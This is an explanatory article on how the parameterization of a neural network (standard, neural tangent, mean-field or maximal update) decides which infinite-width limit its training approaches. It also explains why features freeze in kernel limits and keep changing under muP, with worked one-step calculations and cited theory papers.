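# How parameterization decides which infinite-width limit a neural network approaches, and what this means for arguments from scale

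## What is an infinite-width limit, and why can one network have several?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, arranged in layers of units. The number of units in a layer is its width. An infinite-width limit is what the training of a family of such networks converges to as the width grows without bound. Theorists study these limits because a very wide network is often easier to describe than a moderately wide one. Anyone who widens a network must also decide whether to shrink the random starting weights, and by how much, and whether to take smaller training steps. The rule that settles these choices is called the parameterization. Different parameterizations lead to very different limits. In some, the network's internal representation of its data stays fixed throughout training, while in others it keeps changing.

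It is an empirical question whether the networks people train resemble any of these limits, and if so which. The choice of limit also matters for arguments from scale, because claims about where very large models are heading may presuppose one limit without naming it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews scaling laws, which are empirical curves relating a model's error to its size, data and computing budget, and says they suggest that performance keeps improving with scale in an "infinite everything" limit. It also notes that the exponent of a scaling law can depend on whether the network's features change in training.

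### Layers, activations and training

The plainest architecture is the multilayer perceptron. An input ξ, say the pixel values of an image, passes through L hidden layers of width n. In the notation of Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, the computation runs

h¹ = W¹ξ,  xˡ = φ(hˡ),  hˡ⁺¹ = Wˡ⁺¹xˡ,  f = Wᴸ⁺¹xᴸ.

Each W is a matrix of weights, and hˡ contains the preactivations of layer l. The function φ acts on each preactivation separately to give the activations xˡ. A common choice of φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The activations of the hidden layers are also called the network's features, since the output depends on the input only through them. In classification, the final layer produces one raw output, called a logit, for each class.

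Training starts from matrices of random numbers, usually independent Gaussian draws with mean zero. Choosing these starting values is called initialization. In the standard parameterization (SP), the default in common software, the variance of each draw is proportional to 1/fan-in, where fan-in is the number of inputs to a unit. Fan-in is the size of ξ in the first layer and n in every later one.

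Training then lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Squared-error loss is the squared difference between output and target. Cross-entropy loss first converts the logits into probabilities, by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum, and then takes minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The two losses respond very differently to large outputs. The slope of the squared error grows with the distance from the target, while the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to any one logit never exceeds 1 in size. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights θ a short way downhill,

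θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient computed on a small batch of examples.

This theory relies heavily on coordinate size. Yang and Hu say that a vector v with n entries has coordinate size Θ(nᵏ) when the root-mean-square of its entries, √(‖v‖²/n), stays between two positive constant multiples of nᵏ as n grows. For example, a vector of n ones has Euclidean length √n but coordinate size Θ(1).

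Under SP, the preactivation of a unit in a middle layer is a sum of n activations of size Θ(1), each multiplied by a weight of typical size 1/√n. At initialization the weights have random signs, so the n terms mostly cancel and their sum is only about √n times the size of one term. The preactivation is therefore about √n × 1/√n, which is Θ(1) at any width. If the terms all had the same sign, the preactivation would be about n × 1/√n = √n and would grow with width. Cancellation can be assumed for the initial random weights but not for the changes gradient descent makes to them, because those changes correlate with the activations they multiply.

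### A limit belongs to a family

An infinite-width limit is the limit of a sequence of networks of increasing width, so a single network of width 256 does not have one by itself. The parameterization defines this sequence by specifying a network at each width.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), the paper that turned one parameterization into a practical tuning method, introduces the idea through the central limit theorem. For a simple version, toss n coins, score each as +1 or −1, and multiply the total by a factor c. As n grows, the result approaches a bell curve with standard deviation 1 if c = 1/√n, and shrinks to zero if c = 1/n. If c = 1, the standard deviation grows without bound. At 10,000 tosses, the three standard deviations are 1, 0.01 and 100. At a single toss, all three factors equal 1, so the result can't show which one was used.

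Suppose a network of width 256 in SP trains well with a learning rate of 0.1, and we extend it to width 16,384, which is 64 times wider. If the learning rate scales as 1/n, it falls by a factor of 64, to about 0.0016. If it scales as 1/√n, it falls by a factor of 8, to 0.0125. Both rules give the same network and the same training run at width 256, but they lead to different limits. Yang and Hu showed that 1/n is the largest learning-rate scaling that keeps all values in SP bounded, and that the features freeze in the resulting limit. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) shows that under cross-entropy loss the 1/√n rule also has a well-defined limit, in which the hidden features do change. The results are compatible because the later one allows the logits to diverge, while Yang and Hu require them to stay bounded. Keeping the rate at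 0.1 for every width is also a rule, but a bad one. *Tensor Programs V* gives a small example in which the output blows up with width after one step, so this family has no ordinary limit.

Whole parameterizations can coincide in the same way. The maximal update parameterization (μP) is designed to keep every layer's features changing as the width grows. *Tensor Programs V* shows how to insert constants so that μP agrees exactly with SP at a chosen base width. The settings below are for SGD with a base width of 256, where η is the learning rate that both parameterizations share at that width.

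| Setting | Width 256, SP and μP | Width 16,384, SP | Width 16,384, μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of output weights | 1/256 | 1/16,384 | 1/1,048,576 |
| Learning rate, input weights | η | η | 64η |
| Learning rate, hidden weights | η | η | η |
| Learning rate, output weights | η | η | η/64 |

On its own, the width-256 network is neither an SP network nor a μP network, because the parameterization affects only the relationship between widths (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026, *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*).

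A metanetwork reads the weights of another network and predicts some property of it. Ma and colleagues trained metanetworks on narrow networks, which are plentiful and take little compute to train, and tested them on much wider ones. Performance held up best when the networks being read had followed μP, and it stayed robust at up to 42 times the training width. Their theoretical guarantee puts no restriction on the narrow networks but has to specify the wide ones, because a metanetwork can't apply what it learned from narrow networks to wide ones whose training is unrelated.

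According to *Tensor Programs V*, researchers who aim for record results often tune the learning rate and other settings separately at each model size. No explicit rule then determines how these settings change with width, so the series of models approaches a definite limit only if the tuned settings happen to follow some trend as width increases. One has to measure that trend to know which limit it is.

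### Why theorists take the limit anyway

Modern systems have hundreds of billions of parameters, too many for a theory to track individually. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) compares this situation to the physics of gases. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is derived for infinitely many particles, but it accurately describes a real parcel of gas. In a large enough system, random fluctuations average out and leave a few bulk quantities that obey simple equations. For wide networks, the bulk quantity may be the distribution of weights across a layer, or a function that measures how similarly the network processes two inputs.

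The comparison is a good one, but it obscures the need to choose how a system changes as it grows. In the gas calculation, the volume grows with the number of particles so that the density stays fixed. This rule also defines a family of systems, and it is natural enough to be uncontroversial. Networks have no such obvious quantity to hold fixed. Simon and colleagues themselves note that the rate at which the initial weights shrink with width strongly influences training and leads to one of two qualitatively different limits.

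The scale also differs. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, whereas the widths tested in *Tensor Programs V* range from 256 to 8,192. Under μP, according to the theory that Ma and colleagues use, the gap between a finite network and its limit shrinks like 1/√n, so a network four times as wide is about twice as close to its limit. At width 10,000 the factor 1/√n is 0.01, but the gap is this factor times a constant that depends on the task and on how long training lasts.

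### The first limit: random networks as Gaussian processes

The earliest result of this kind concerns untrained networks. The short history in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) begins with the statistician Radford Neal, who was working on Bayesian neural networks in the mid-1990s. A Bayesian puts a probability distribution over the weights before seeing any data. This distribution matters mainly for the distribution over functions that it implies, since nobody has beliefs about individual weights. Neal asked what the distribution over functions becomes as the number of hidden units N goes to infinity.

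*MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Neal, 2022) gives the argument for a network with one hidden layer. The output at a given input is a bias plus a sum of N terms, each the activation of a hidden unit multiplied by its output weight. The terms are independent and have mean zero and finite variance, so by the central limit theorem their sum becomes Gaussian as N grows. The sum converges to a fixed distribution if the spread of the output weights scales as 1/√N. By the same reasoning, the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit, which means that the limiting random function is a Gaussian process. Its mean and covariance function describe it completely, where the covariance function gives how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together.

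In *Computing with Infinite Networks*, Williams (1996) worked out the covariance function for two kinds of hidden unit. This made it possible to compute an infinite network's predictions with matrix operations, without building a network, which could be easier than computing with a finite one.

Neal saw at once that this limit also had a drawback. Each output weight goes to zero as N grows, so no single hidden unit matters. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2022) quotes Neal writing in 1995 that such units "do not represent 'hidden features'" of the data. Neal's alternative was to draw the output weights from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, and to scale their spread as 1/N. A few units then keep a large influence however wide the network becomes, and the limit exists but is not Gaussian. *Beyond Gaussian Processes* (Der and Lee,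 2005) later analyzed this whole class of limits. So the architecture did not determine the limit even in this work from the 1990s, although the two cases differ in the shape of the weight distribution as well as its scaling. The non-Gaussian limit was more interesting but less tractable. Neal knew of no feasible way to do inference with it directly, and concluded that "actual networks might be useful after all".

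In 2017 and 2018 researchers extended the Gaussian result to deep networks; Neal credits Lee and colleagues. The method is to apply the central limit theorem to each hidden layer in turn. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, set out the resulting recursion. Let the biases have variance β and the weights variance ω/n, and write Kˡ(ξ, ζ) for the covariance between a layer-l preactivation at input ξ and the same preactivation at input ζ. Then

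Kˡ⁺¹(ξ, ζ) = β + ω · E[φ(u)φ(v)],

where u and v are Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from Kˡ. The random matrices have dropped out, and a short calculation per layer replaces them. For ReLU with β = 0 and ω = 2, for instance, the variance at any input passes from layer to layer unchanged: ReLU discards half of the mean square, and the factor of 2 restores it.

All of this describes a network at initialization. Huang and Deng distinguish two ways gradient descent can then change an infinitely wide network. In the neural tangent regime, each weight moves so little that the features don't change, while in the mean-field regime the distribution of the weights itself evolves. According to Lavie and colleagues, the initialization scale, learning rate and width together determine which regime applies. Neal's choice of 1/√N suited his aim of having a random function that was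 interesting before any data arrived. Scaling Gaussian output weights as 1/N makes that function vanish in the limit, so it is useless as a Bayesian prior, but training can still make it grow.

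## Why does widening a shallow network freeze its features under one scaling and not another?

Output multipliers of 1/√n and 1/n give different random functions before training starts. They also determine how far the hidden units can move during training. One step of gradient descent on a small network can show this, and Yang and Hu use such a step to motivate their general theory.

### One step of gradient descent

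Take a network with one hidden layer of n units. To keep the algebra short, let the input ξ be a single number. The output is

f(ξ) = m · Σᵢ vᵢ φ(hᵢ(ξ)),  where hᵢ(ξ) = uᵢξ.

Unit i has an input weight uᵢ and an output weight vᵢ. All the weights start as independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 1, so their typical initial size is the same at every width, and the scaling comes from the multiplier m. The neural tangent parameterization (NTP) sets m = 1/√n and keeps the learning rate η at a constant η₀. The mean-field parameterization sets m = 1/n and uses a learning rate n times as large, η = nη₀.

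Now train on one example with input ζ. Let χ be the slope of the loss with respect to the output at ζ, which is negative if the output is too low. By the chain rule, one step changes the weights of unit i by

Δuᵢ = −ηχ · m vᵢ φ′(hᵢ(ζ)) ζ,  Δvᵢ = −ηχ · m φ(hᵢ(ζ)).

The preactivation at any input ξ changes by Δuᵢ times ξ, so

Δhᵢ(ξ) = −ηm · χ vᵢ φ′(hᵢ(ζ)) ζξ.

Every factor after ηm has size Θ(1) at any width, so ηm sets the size of the change. Under NTP it is η₀/√n, which goes to zero as the network widens. Under the mean-field parameterization it is nη₀ × 1/n = η₀, which doesn't depend on width at all. With η₀ = 1 and the other factors near 1, the orders of magnitude are:

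| Width n | Change in one hidden unit, NTP | Effect of that change on the output, NTP | Sum of these effects over n units, NTP | Change in one hidden unit, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 |

The mean-field parameterization needs its larger learning rate. With m = 1/n and η = η₀, each hidden unit and the output would move by only about 1/n, so a very wide network would not train. The larger learning rate is easy to miss in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018), which puts the factor 1/n in front of the output but leaves it out of the SGD update. This amounts to multiplying the learning rate by n.

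### How the output moves when the hidden units barely do

The table contains an apparent paradox. Under NTP each hidden unit moves less and less as the network widens, yet the output moves by the same amount. To see why, split the change in the output into three parts:

Δf = m Σᵢ vᵢ Δxᵢ + m Σᵢ Δvᵢ xᵢ + m Σᵢ Δvᵢ Δxᵢ,

where xᵢ = φ(hᵢ), as before. The first part comes from the change in the hidden units, the second from the change in the output weights, and the third from the two changes together.

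In the first part, gradient descent moves unit i in proportion to its output weight vᵢ, and the output then multiplies this movement by vᵢ again. The product contains vᵢ², which is never negative, so the n contributions have the same sign and add up instead of canceling.

For example, in a ReLU network of width 10,000 under NTP, with ξ = ζ = 1, η₀ = 1 and χ = −1, about 5,000 units are active. Each of these moves by 0.01vᵢ, and the multiplier is also 0.01, so each adds 0.0001vᵢ² to the output. These contributions are all positive and vᵢ² averages 1, so they total about 0.5. With random signs, they would add up to only about 0.01. The second part works the same way, with xᵢ² in place of vᵢ², and adds another 0.5, so the output rises by about 1.

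The parameterizations differ in the third part. Under NTP it has size n × (1/√n)³ = 1/√n and vanishes in the limit, while under the mean-field parameterization it has size n × 1/n = 1. Yang and Hu point out that when φ is the identity function, the third part is proportional to η², so once the output is no longer zero, doubling the learning rate doesn't simply double the change in the function at each step.

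The same calculation works for any other multiplier m. The output moves by about n × ηm², so a change of order one requires a learning rate η of about 1/(nm²). Each hidden unit then moves by ηm, or about 1/(nm), which is 1/√n for NTP and 1 for the mean-field parameterization. An intermediate choice such as m = n^(−3/4) gives n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at width 10,000 and about 0.03 at width 1,000,000. The features still freeze as the width grows, but more slowly. If m shrinks faster than 1/n, the hidden units move further as the width grows and training becomes unstable, so 1/n is the boundary between freezing and instability.

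### The neural tangent kernel

The first two parts of Δf have a common form. Under NTP, define

K(ξ, ζ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [vᵢ² φ′(hᵢ(ξ)) φ′(hᵢ(ζ)) ξζ + φ(hᵢ(ξ)) φ(hᵢ(ζ))].

This is the inner product of the gradient of f(ξ) and the gradient of f(ζ), both taken with respect to all the weights. It is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and in this case two inputs are similar if the same weight changes would raise the output at both. When the network trains on input ξₜ at step t, the output at every other input follows

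fₜ₊₁(ξ) = fₜ(ξ) − η K(ξ, ξₜ) χₜ.

This rule is called kernel gradient descent. Any smooth network approximately follows it for a small enough step, if K is recomputed from the current weights each time. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that this recomputation is unnecessary for a very wide network under NTP. K is an average over n independent units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a value that does not depend on the random draw. It keeps this value during training because the hᵢ and vᵢ in it hardly change. The proof covers fully connected networks of any fixed depth. The paper also addresses the apparent paradox above, noting that individual activations change less as the width grows, but that their combined change is large enough for the lower layers to contribute to learning.

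For ReLU units the limiting kernel has a simple formula. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give the contribution of each layer for inputs with any number of coordinates. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle ω to each other, and weights of variance 1, the sum of the two is

K = [2(π − ω) cos ω + sin ω] / 2π.

The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs, about 0.16 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. So a training step on one input that moves the output there by 1 also moves it by about 0.16 at every perpendicular input. These proportions don't depend on the dataset or change during training.

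With a fixed kernel and squared-error loss, training has an exact solution. Let X be the training inputs, Y their targets and f₀ the random function at initialization. When training with small steps has converged, the prediction at a new input is

f(ξ) = f₀(ξ) + K(ξ, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)).

This is kernel regression, a method much older than the NTK, applied to the error of f₀. Error along an eigenvector of K(X, X) with eigenvalue λ decays like e^(−ηλt), so a direction with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to fit. Jacot and colleagues give this as a theoretical reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow directions, which may be mostly noise.

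Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, described the same limit in terms of the weights. Under NTP the weight vector of our shallow network has length of order √n. A training step changes about 2n weights by about 1/√n each, which adds up to a distance of order 1. Over such a relatively short distance, the network is nearly equal to its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights,

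f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The expansion is linear in the weights θ but nonlinear in the input. Lee and colleagues proved that for learning rates below a threshold, gradient descent on the real network stays within a distance of order 1/√n of gradient descent on the expansion. They also measured how far the weights moved in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained for 2¹⁷ steps (about 131,000) on 128 images of handwritten digits. The relative change in the input and output weights fell as 1/√n, in line with the calculation above, while the relative change in the weights between hidden layers fell as 1/n. The change in the kernel was closer to 1/n than to the theoretical bound of 1/√n.

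Lee and colleagues showed that if only the output layer trains, the fully trained infinite network is a draw from the Bayesian posterior of Neal's Gaussian process. If all layers train, the outputs still follow a Gaussian process throughout training, but in general it isn't the posterior of any probabilistic model.

### Why pretraining doesn't help in the kernel regime

Much of deep learning depends on transfer, which means training a network on a large general dataset (pretraining) and then using what it learned for another task. The simplest version, linear transfer learning, replaces the output layer and trains only the new one, keeping the hidden features fixed.

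The new layer computes g(ξ) = (1/√n) Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ(ξ), with new weights wᵢ that start at zero. A gradient step on an example with input ζ changes wᵢ in proportion to xᵢ(ζ), and so changes g(ξ) by −ηχ F(ξ, ζ), where

F(ξ, ζ) = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ(ξ) xᵢ(ζ).

Yang and Hu call F the feature kernel. The new layer depends on the pretrained features only through F, so pretraining can help it only by changing F. Under NTP, each activation changes by about 1/√n, and F, an average over units, changes by at most that order. In the infinite-width limit, F stays exactly as it was at random initialization, so a network pretrained on a billion examples gives the same results on the new task as one with no pretraining. Under the mean-field parameterization, the activations change by order one, and in general these changes correlate with the activations they multiply in F, so F changes too.

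Under NTP, what the hidden layer learns can be read only through the output layer it was trained with. In the width-10,000 example, the movement of the hidden units accounted for half of the output change because each unit had moved in the direction of its own output weight vᵢ. Linear transfer discards these weights. If we attach random new output weights to the same 5,000 active units, the signs no longer match, and the movement contributes about 0.007 instead of 0.5.

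Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the whole network on the new task, doesn't help either. Yang and Hu prove that in the kernel limit, pretraining gives no advantage over random initialization, even if every layer trains afterwards and even if the new output layer is itself a deep network. Pretraining can help only if the old output layer stays in place, because training on the new task then starts from the pretrained function, which can be better than starting from a random one.

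*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* compares the two limits using Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. In the NTK limit, the vectors for large US cities and for states are scattered essentially at random. In the feature-learning limit, the cities and states form separate groups, and finite-width networks separate them more clearly as width grows.

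### The mean-field limit

Under the mean-field parameterization, the weights of every hidden unit keep changing during training, so a fixed kernel can't describe it. The limit is still simpler than the finite network because the output is an average over units, (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢξ), which depends only on the fraction of units with each combination of weights. As n grows, one can therefore replace the list of units with a distribution ρ over the weights θ = (u, v) of a single unit, and ask how ρ changes.

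Mei and colleagues derived the equation for squared-error loss. Write σ(ξ; θ) for the output of a unit with weights θ, and let E denote the average over the data. Up to a factor that sets the speed of training,

∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ ∇Ψ),  Ψ(θ) = −E[y σ(ξ; θ)] + ∫ E[σ(ξ; θ) σ(ξ; θ′)] ρ(θ′) dθ′.

Each unit moves downhill on Ψ. The first term lowers Ψ where a unit's output correlates with the target, and the second raises it where the unit would duplicate the other units' output. Ψ depends on ρ, so it changes as the units move. Mei and colleagues compare the units to the particles of a gas, with ρ as its density.

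The width does not appear in this equation. Once n is much larger than the number of weights per unit, adding units changes neither the course of training nor the number of steps it takes. Mei and colleagues checked the equation on an artificial task, separating two clouds of points with the same center but different spreads. They trained 800 hidden units on points with 40 coordinates, and the distribution of weight lengths closely followed the equation's numerical solution throughout training.

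The equation doesn't guarantee that training finds the best network. The loss is a convex function of ρ, so it has no bad local minima if ρ can change freely. But units move continuously and can't jump from one region of weight space to another, so gradient descent can still get stuck. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, showed that in the infinite-width limit, gradient descent reaches the global optimum if the initial weights are diverse enough. Mei and colleagues proved that SGD with added noise gets close to the optimum in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the width.

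Two more groups reached this limit at almost the same time. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, also treated the units as interacting particles. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved convergence as a law of large numbers, with the number of units and the number of SGD steps growing together. They also showed that the trained weights of different units become statistically independent in the limit, because each unit responds only to the average of all the others. The four mean-field papers appeared in April and May 2018, and the paper by Jacot and colleagues in June described an incompatible infinite-width limit of the same shallow network. The mean-field results covered only networks with one hidden layer, where the mean-field parameterization and μP are equivalent.

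### Changing the regime without changing the width

Early work on the kernel limit tended to attribute linearization to width. Lee and colleagues stressed that their linearization holds in both the standard parameterization and NTP, and concluded that width causes it rather than the particular parameterization. Chizat and colleagues argued instead that the cause is a choice of scale, often an implicit one.

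The disagreement is mostly about which families of networks to compare. Lee and colleagues note that a standard network trains exactly like an NTP network if the learning rate of each layer is adjusted with width. The two networks they compared therefore belong to the same family, in which width does cause linearization. They set aside the mean-field papers for using a different scaling and only one hidden layer, but those papers show that width does not cause linearization in another family. Chizat and colleagues accept that very wide networks with the usual random initialization become linear.

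Chizat and colleagues showed that a smooth model whose output is zero at initialization trains like its linear approximation if the output is multiplied by a large constant α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α to change the output by order one. In the Taylor expansion of the scaled output, the first-order term contributes about α × 1/α = 1, and the second-order term contributes about α × (1/α)² = 1/α, which is negligible when α is large. They named this lazy training. The argument doesn't depend on width, so lazy training can happen in a model with few parameters, including one that isn't a neural network.

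The zero initial output matters because a large α would otherwise also magnify the initial error, and the weights would have to move further to correct it. One way to make the initial output zero is to create the hidden units in pairs with equal input weights and opposite output weights.

"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" derives a bound of order 1/√n + 1/(nm) on how far training departs from the linear approximation, for a shallow network whose output multiplier m varies with its width n. The second term is the same quantity that gave the movement of the hidden units above. As n grows, it goes to zero for m = 1/√n and stays constant for m = 1/n. Width matters here only by making nm large, which raising m also does at any fixed width.

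Chizat and colleagues tested this by training a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a smaller "teacher" network with three hidden units. In one version, the student had 200 ReLU units and two-dimensional inputs, so they could plot the path of every unit on a plane. They varied the standard deviation of the initial weights, which in this network has the same effect as rescaling the output. The units moved a long way and lined up with the teacher's when the standard deviation was 0.1, but hardly moved when it was 2.

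Simon and colleagues reproduced the experiment in 2026 by changing the output scale directly. Their student also has 200 hidden units, and its output multiplier is α/n. With α = 0.1, the weights grow substantially and cluster around the three directions of the teacher's units. With α = 30, they barely move, although the loss still falls. At this width, the mean-field multiplier corresponds to α = 1 and the NTP multiplier to α = √200, or about 14, so the two runs fall a little outside this range, one on each side. Since nm equals α here, the rule 1/(nm) predicts that hidden units move 300 times as far in the first run as in the second, whatever the width.

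The effect also appears in deep networks. Chizat and colleagues multiplied the outputs of two standard image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, by 10 million. After training, essentially every ReLU unit was active for the same images as before, and the classifiers were much less accurate than the ordinary versions.

Rescaling a network's output can also keep its features from freezing as it widens. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, start from an NTP network, multiply its output by α and scale the learning rate as 1/α² to keep training stable. The preactivations then change by about 1/(α√n) per step, where n is the width. This change goes to zero as the network widens if α is fixed, but stays constant if α = 1/√n, which gives μP.

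*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) treats the choice of scaling as a single adjustable setting, called richness, with NTP at one end and μP at the other. At any finite width, behavior changes smoothly between the two ends, so a network can be partly lazy. The division becomes sharp only when the width goes to infinity with the richness exponent held fixed, in which case every setting short of the μP end becomes lazy.

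## Which limits are possible for deep networks?

In a shallow network, the multiplier on the output determines whether the network approaches the kernel limit or the mean-field limit. A deep network has many more possible schemes, because it also has n × n matrices between its hidden layers, and each layer can have its own multiplier, starting variance and learning rate. Yang and Hu classified every scheme in which these settings are powers of the width and found that all the usable ones lead to one of two kinds of limit.

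### Parameterizations as exponents

Yang and Hu call these schemes abc-parameterizations, after three kinds of exponent:

- Layer l multiplies its input by Wˡ = n^(−aₗ) wˡ, and gradient descent adjusts wˡ.
- The entries of wˡ start as Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance n^(−2bₗ).
- The learning rate is ηn^(−c), where η does not depend on the width.

Layer 1 holds the input weights and layers 2 to L hold the hidden weights. The subscript o marks the output layer.

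Different exponents can describe the same training run. The entries of Wˡ start with size n^(−(aₗ+bₗ)). By the chain rule, a training step changes wˡ in proportion to n^(−aₗ) × n^(−c), and the multiplier then multiplies this change by another n^(−aₗ), so Wˡ has an effective learning rate of n^(−(2aₗ+c)). Adding a number θ to every aₗ, subtracting θ from every bₗ and subtracting 2θ from c changes neither the initial size nor the effective learning rate, so the network computes the same function at every step.

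For instance, the shallow mean-field parameterization has multiplier exponents 0 and 1, with b = 0 and c = −1. Setting θ = −1/2 changes the multiplier exponents to −1/2 and 1/2, b to 1/2, and c to 0, which gives μP for a network with one hidden layer.

The table lists the values for the input, hidden and output weights in that order. The mean-field column has no hidden weights.

| | SP, learning rate 1/n | NTP | Mean-field, one hidden layer | μP |
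|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier exponent a | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, –, 1 | −1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Initialization exponent b | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, –, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Learning-rate exponent c | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Initial size of W | 1, 1/√n, 1/√n | 1, 1/√n, 1/√n | 1, –, 1/n | 1, 1/√n, 1/n |
| Effective learning rate | 1/n, 1/n, 1/n | 1, 1/n, 1/n | n, –, 1/n | n, 1, 1/n |
| Feature exponent r | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

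SP and NTP differ only in how fast the input weights learn. Compared with both, μP has smaller output weights and faster learning in the layers below.

### How far the features move

The exponent r in the last row measures feature learning. Training changes each feature in the last hidden layer by about n^(−r), so the change is independent of width if r = 0 and shrinks like 1/√n if r = 1/2.

We can find r by looking at what one training step does to a hidden matrix. The step adds a multiple of the outer product g xᵀ, where x is the vector of activations entering the layer and g is the gradient of the output with respect to the preactivations leaving it. If the next input sends activations x̄ into the layer, the added matrix contributes a multiple of (xᵀx̄) g to the preactivations.

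The inner product xᵀx̄ has n terms. Activations at two inputs usually correlate, so the terms don't cancel and their sum is about n. The entries of g are about as large as the output weights, because backpropagation starts from those weights and the hidden matrices roughly preserve sizes on the way down. The hidden weights therefore move the features by about

n × (effective learning rate) × (size of output weights).

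For the input weights, the inner product runs over the fixed number of coordinates in ξ, so the factor n is missing.

Under SP with learning rate 1/n, the output weights have size 1/√n, and the hidden weights move the features by n × 1/n × 1/√n = 1/√n. Under NTP, the hidden weights also move the features by 1/√n, and the input weights move them by 1 × 1/√n = 1/√n. Under μP, the output weights have size 1/n, so the hidden weights move the features by n × 1 × 1/n = 1, and the input weights move them by n × 1/n = 1.

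Yang and Hu's general formula adds up the same exponents:

r = min(aₒ + bₒ, 2aₒ + c) + c − 1 + min(2a₁ + 1, 2a₂, 2a₃, …).

The minimum on the left gives the size of the output weights, including both their starting values and what training adds. The minimum on the right comes from the layer whose weights move the features most. For NTP, r = min(1/2, 1) + 0 − 1 + min(1, 1, …) = 1/2.

### Which parameterizations are usable

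Yang and Hu call a parameterization stable if the preactivations and activations have size Θ(1) at initialization, and if neither they nor the logits grow with width during training. In terms of the exponents, this requires

a₁ + b₁ = 0,  aₗ + bₗ = 1/2 for the hidden layers,  aₒ + bₒ ≥ 1/2,

r ≥ 0,

2aₒ + c ≥ 1,  aₒ + bₒ + r ≥ 1.

The conditions on aₗ + bₗ and aₒ + bₒ keep the random starting network at a constant scale, and r ≥ 0 keeps the features from blowing up. The other two conditions concern how training changes the logits. Training changes each output weight by about n^(−(2aₒ+c)), and these changes are aligned with the features the weights multiply, so summing over n weights adds about n^(1−(2aₒ+c)) to the logits. The features also move by about n^(−r), aligned with the initial output weights, which adds about n^(1−(aₒ+bₒ+r)).

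If both contributions vanish as n grows, the network's function never changes, and Yang and Hu call the parameterization trivial. A stable parameterization is nontrivial exactly when 2aₒ + c = 1 or aₒ + bₒ + r = 1. All four columns of the table satisfy both equations.

SP needs such a small learning rate because it has aₒ = 0, so these conditions require c to be at least 1. Yang and Hu checked this by training ReLU networks with two hidden layers and squared-error loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes. The largest learning rate at which the networks still trained fell as 1/n under SP and stayed constant under μP. A learning rate of 1/√n gives r = 0 under SP, but training isn't stable because the logits grow like √n.

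The last condition also means that every stable, nontrivial limit with feature learning starts from a function that is zero at every input. If r = 0, then aₒ + bₒ must be at least 1, so the initial output weights have size 1/n or smaller. The initial output is a sum of n such weights with random signs, so its size is at most about 1/√n, which goes to zero as n grows.

From there the limiting network follows a path that doesn't depend on the random initialization, unlike in Neal's Gaussian process limit. In Microsoft's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*, Yoshua Bengio points out that the variation between initializations therefore can't measure the model's uncertainty.

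### Deriving μP

Yang and Hu derived μP by correcting SP in two steps. Suppose a training step changes each of the n preactivations in the last hidden layer by δ. As in a shallow network, the effects of these changes on the output add up. With output weights of size 1/√n, the output changes by about n × 1/√n × δ = √n δ. At width 10,000, moving the features by 1 would move the output by 100, so the features can move by only 0.01 if the output change is to stay near 1.

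Dividing the output by √n removes this conflict. The output weights then have size 1/n, so the output changes by n × 1/n × δ = δ, and both changes can be of order one. This corresponds to setting aₒ = 1/2 and c = 0 and keeping the other SP exponents unchanged.

This is enough for r = 0, but the first hidden layer still doesn't learn. Its weights have an effective learning rate of 1 and gradients of size 1/n, so its preactivations change by only 1/n. Yang and Hu therefore also set a₁ = −1/2 and b₁ = 1/2, which leaves the network at initialization unchanged but multiplies the input weights' effective learning rate by n.

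Yang and Hu call an update to a weight matrix maximal if the change in the matrix shifts the preactivations it feeds by Θ(1). Under μP, every layer's update is maximal, including the output layer's, and the movement of the features, passed through the initial output weights, also changes the output by Θ(1). μP is the only stable abc-parameterization with all these properties, apart from versions equivalent under the symmetry. In other feature-learning parameterizations, any matrix that is not updated maximally stays at its random initial value in the limit. If one layer learns features, every layer above it does too, but the layers below it may not.

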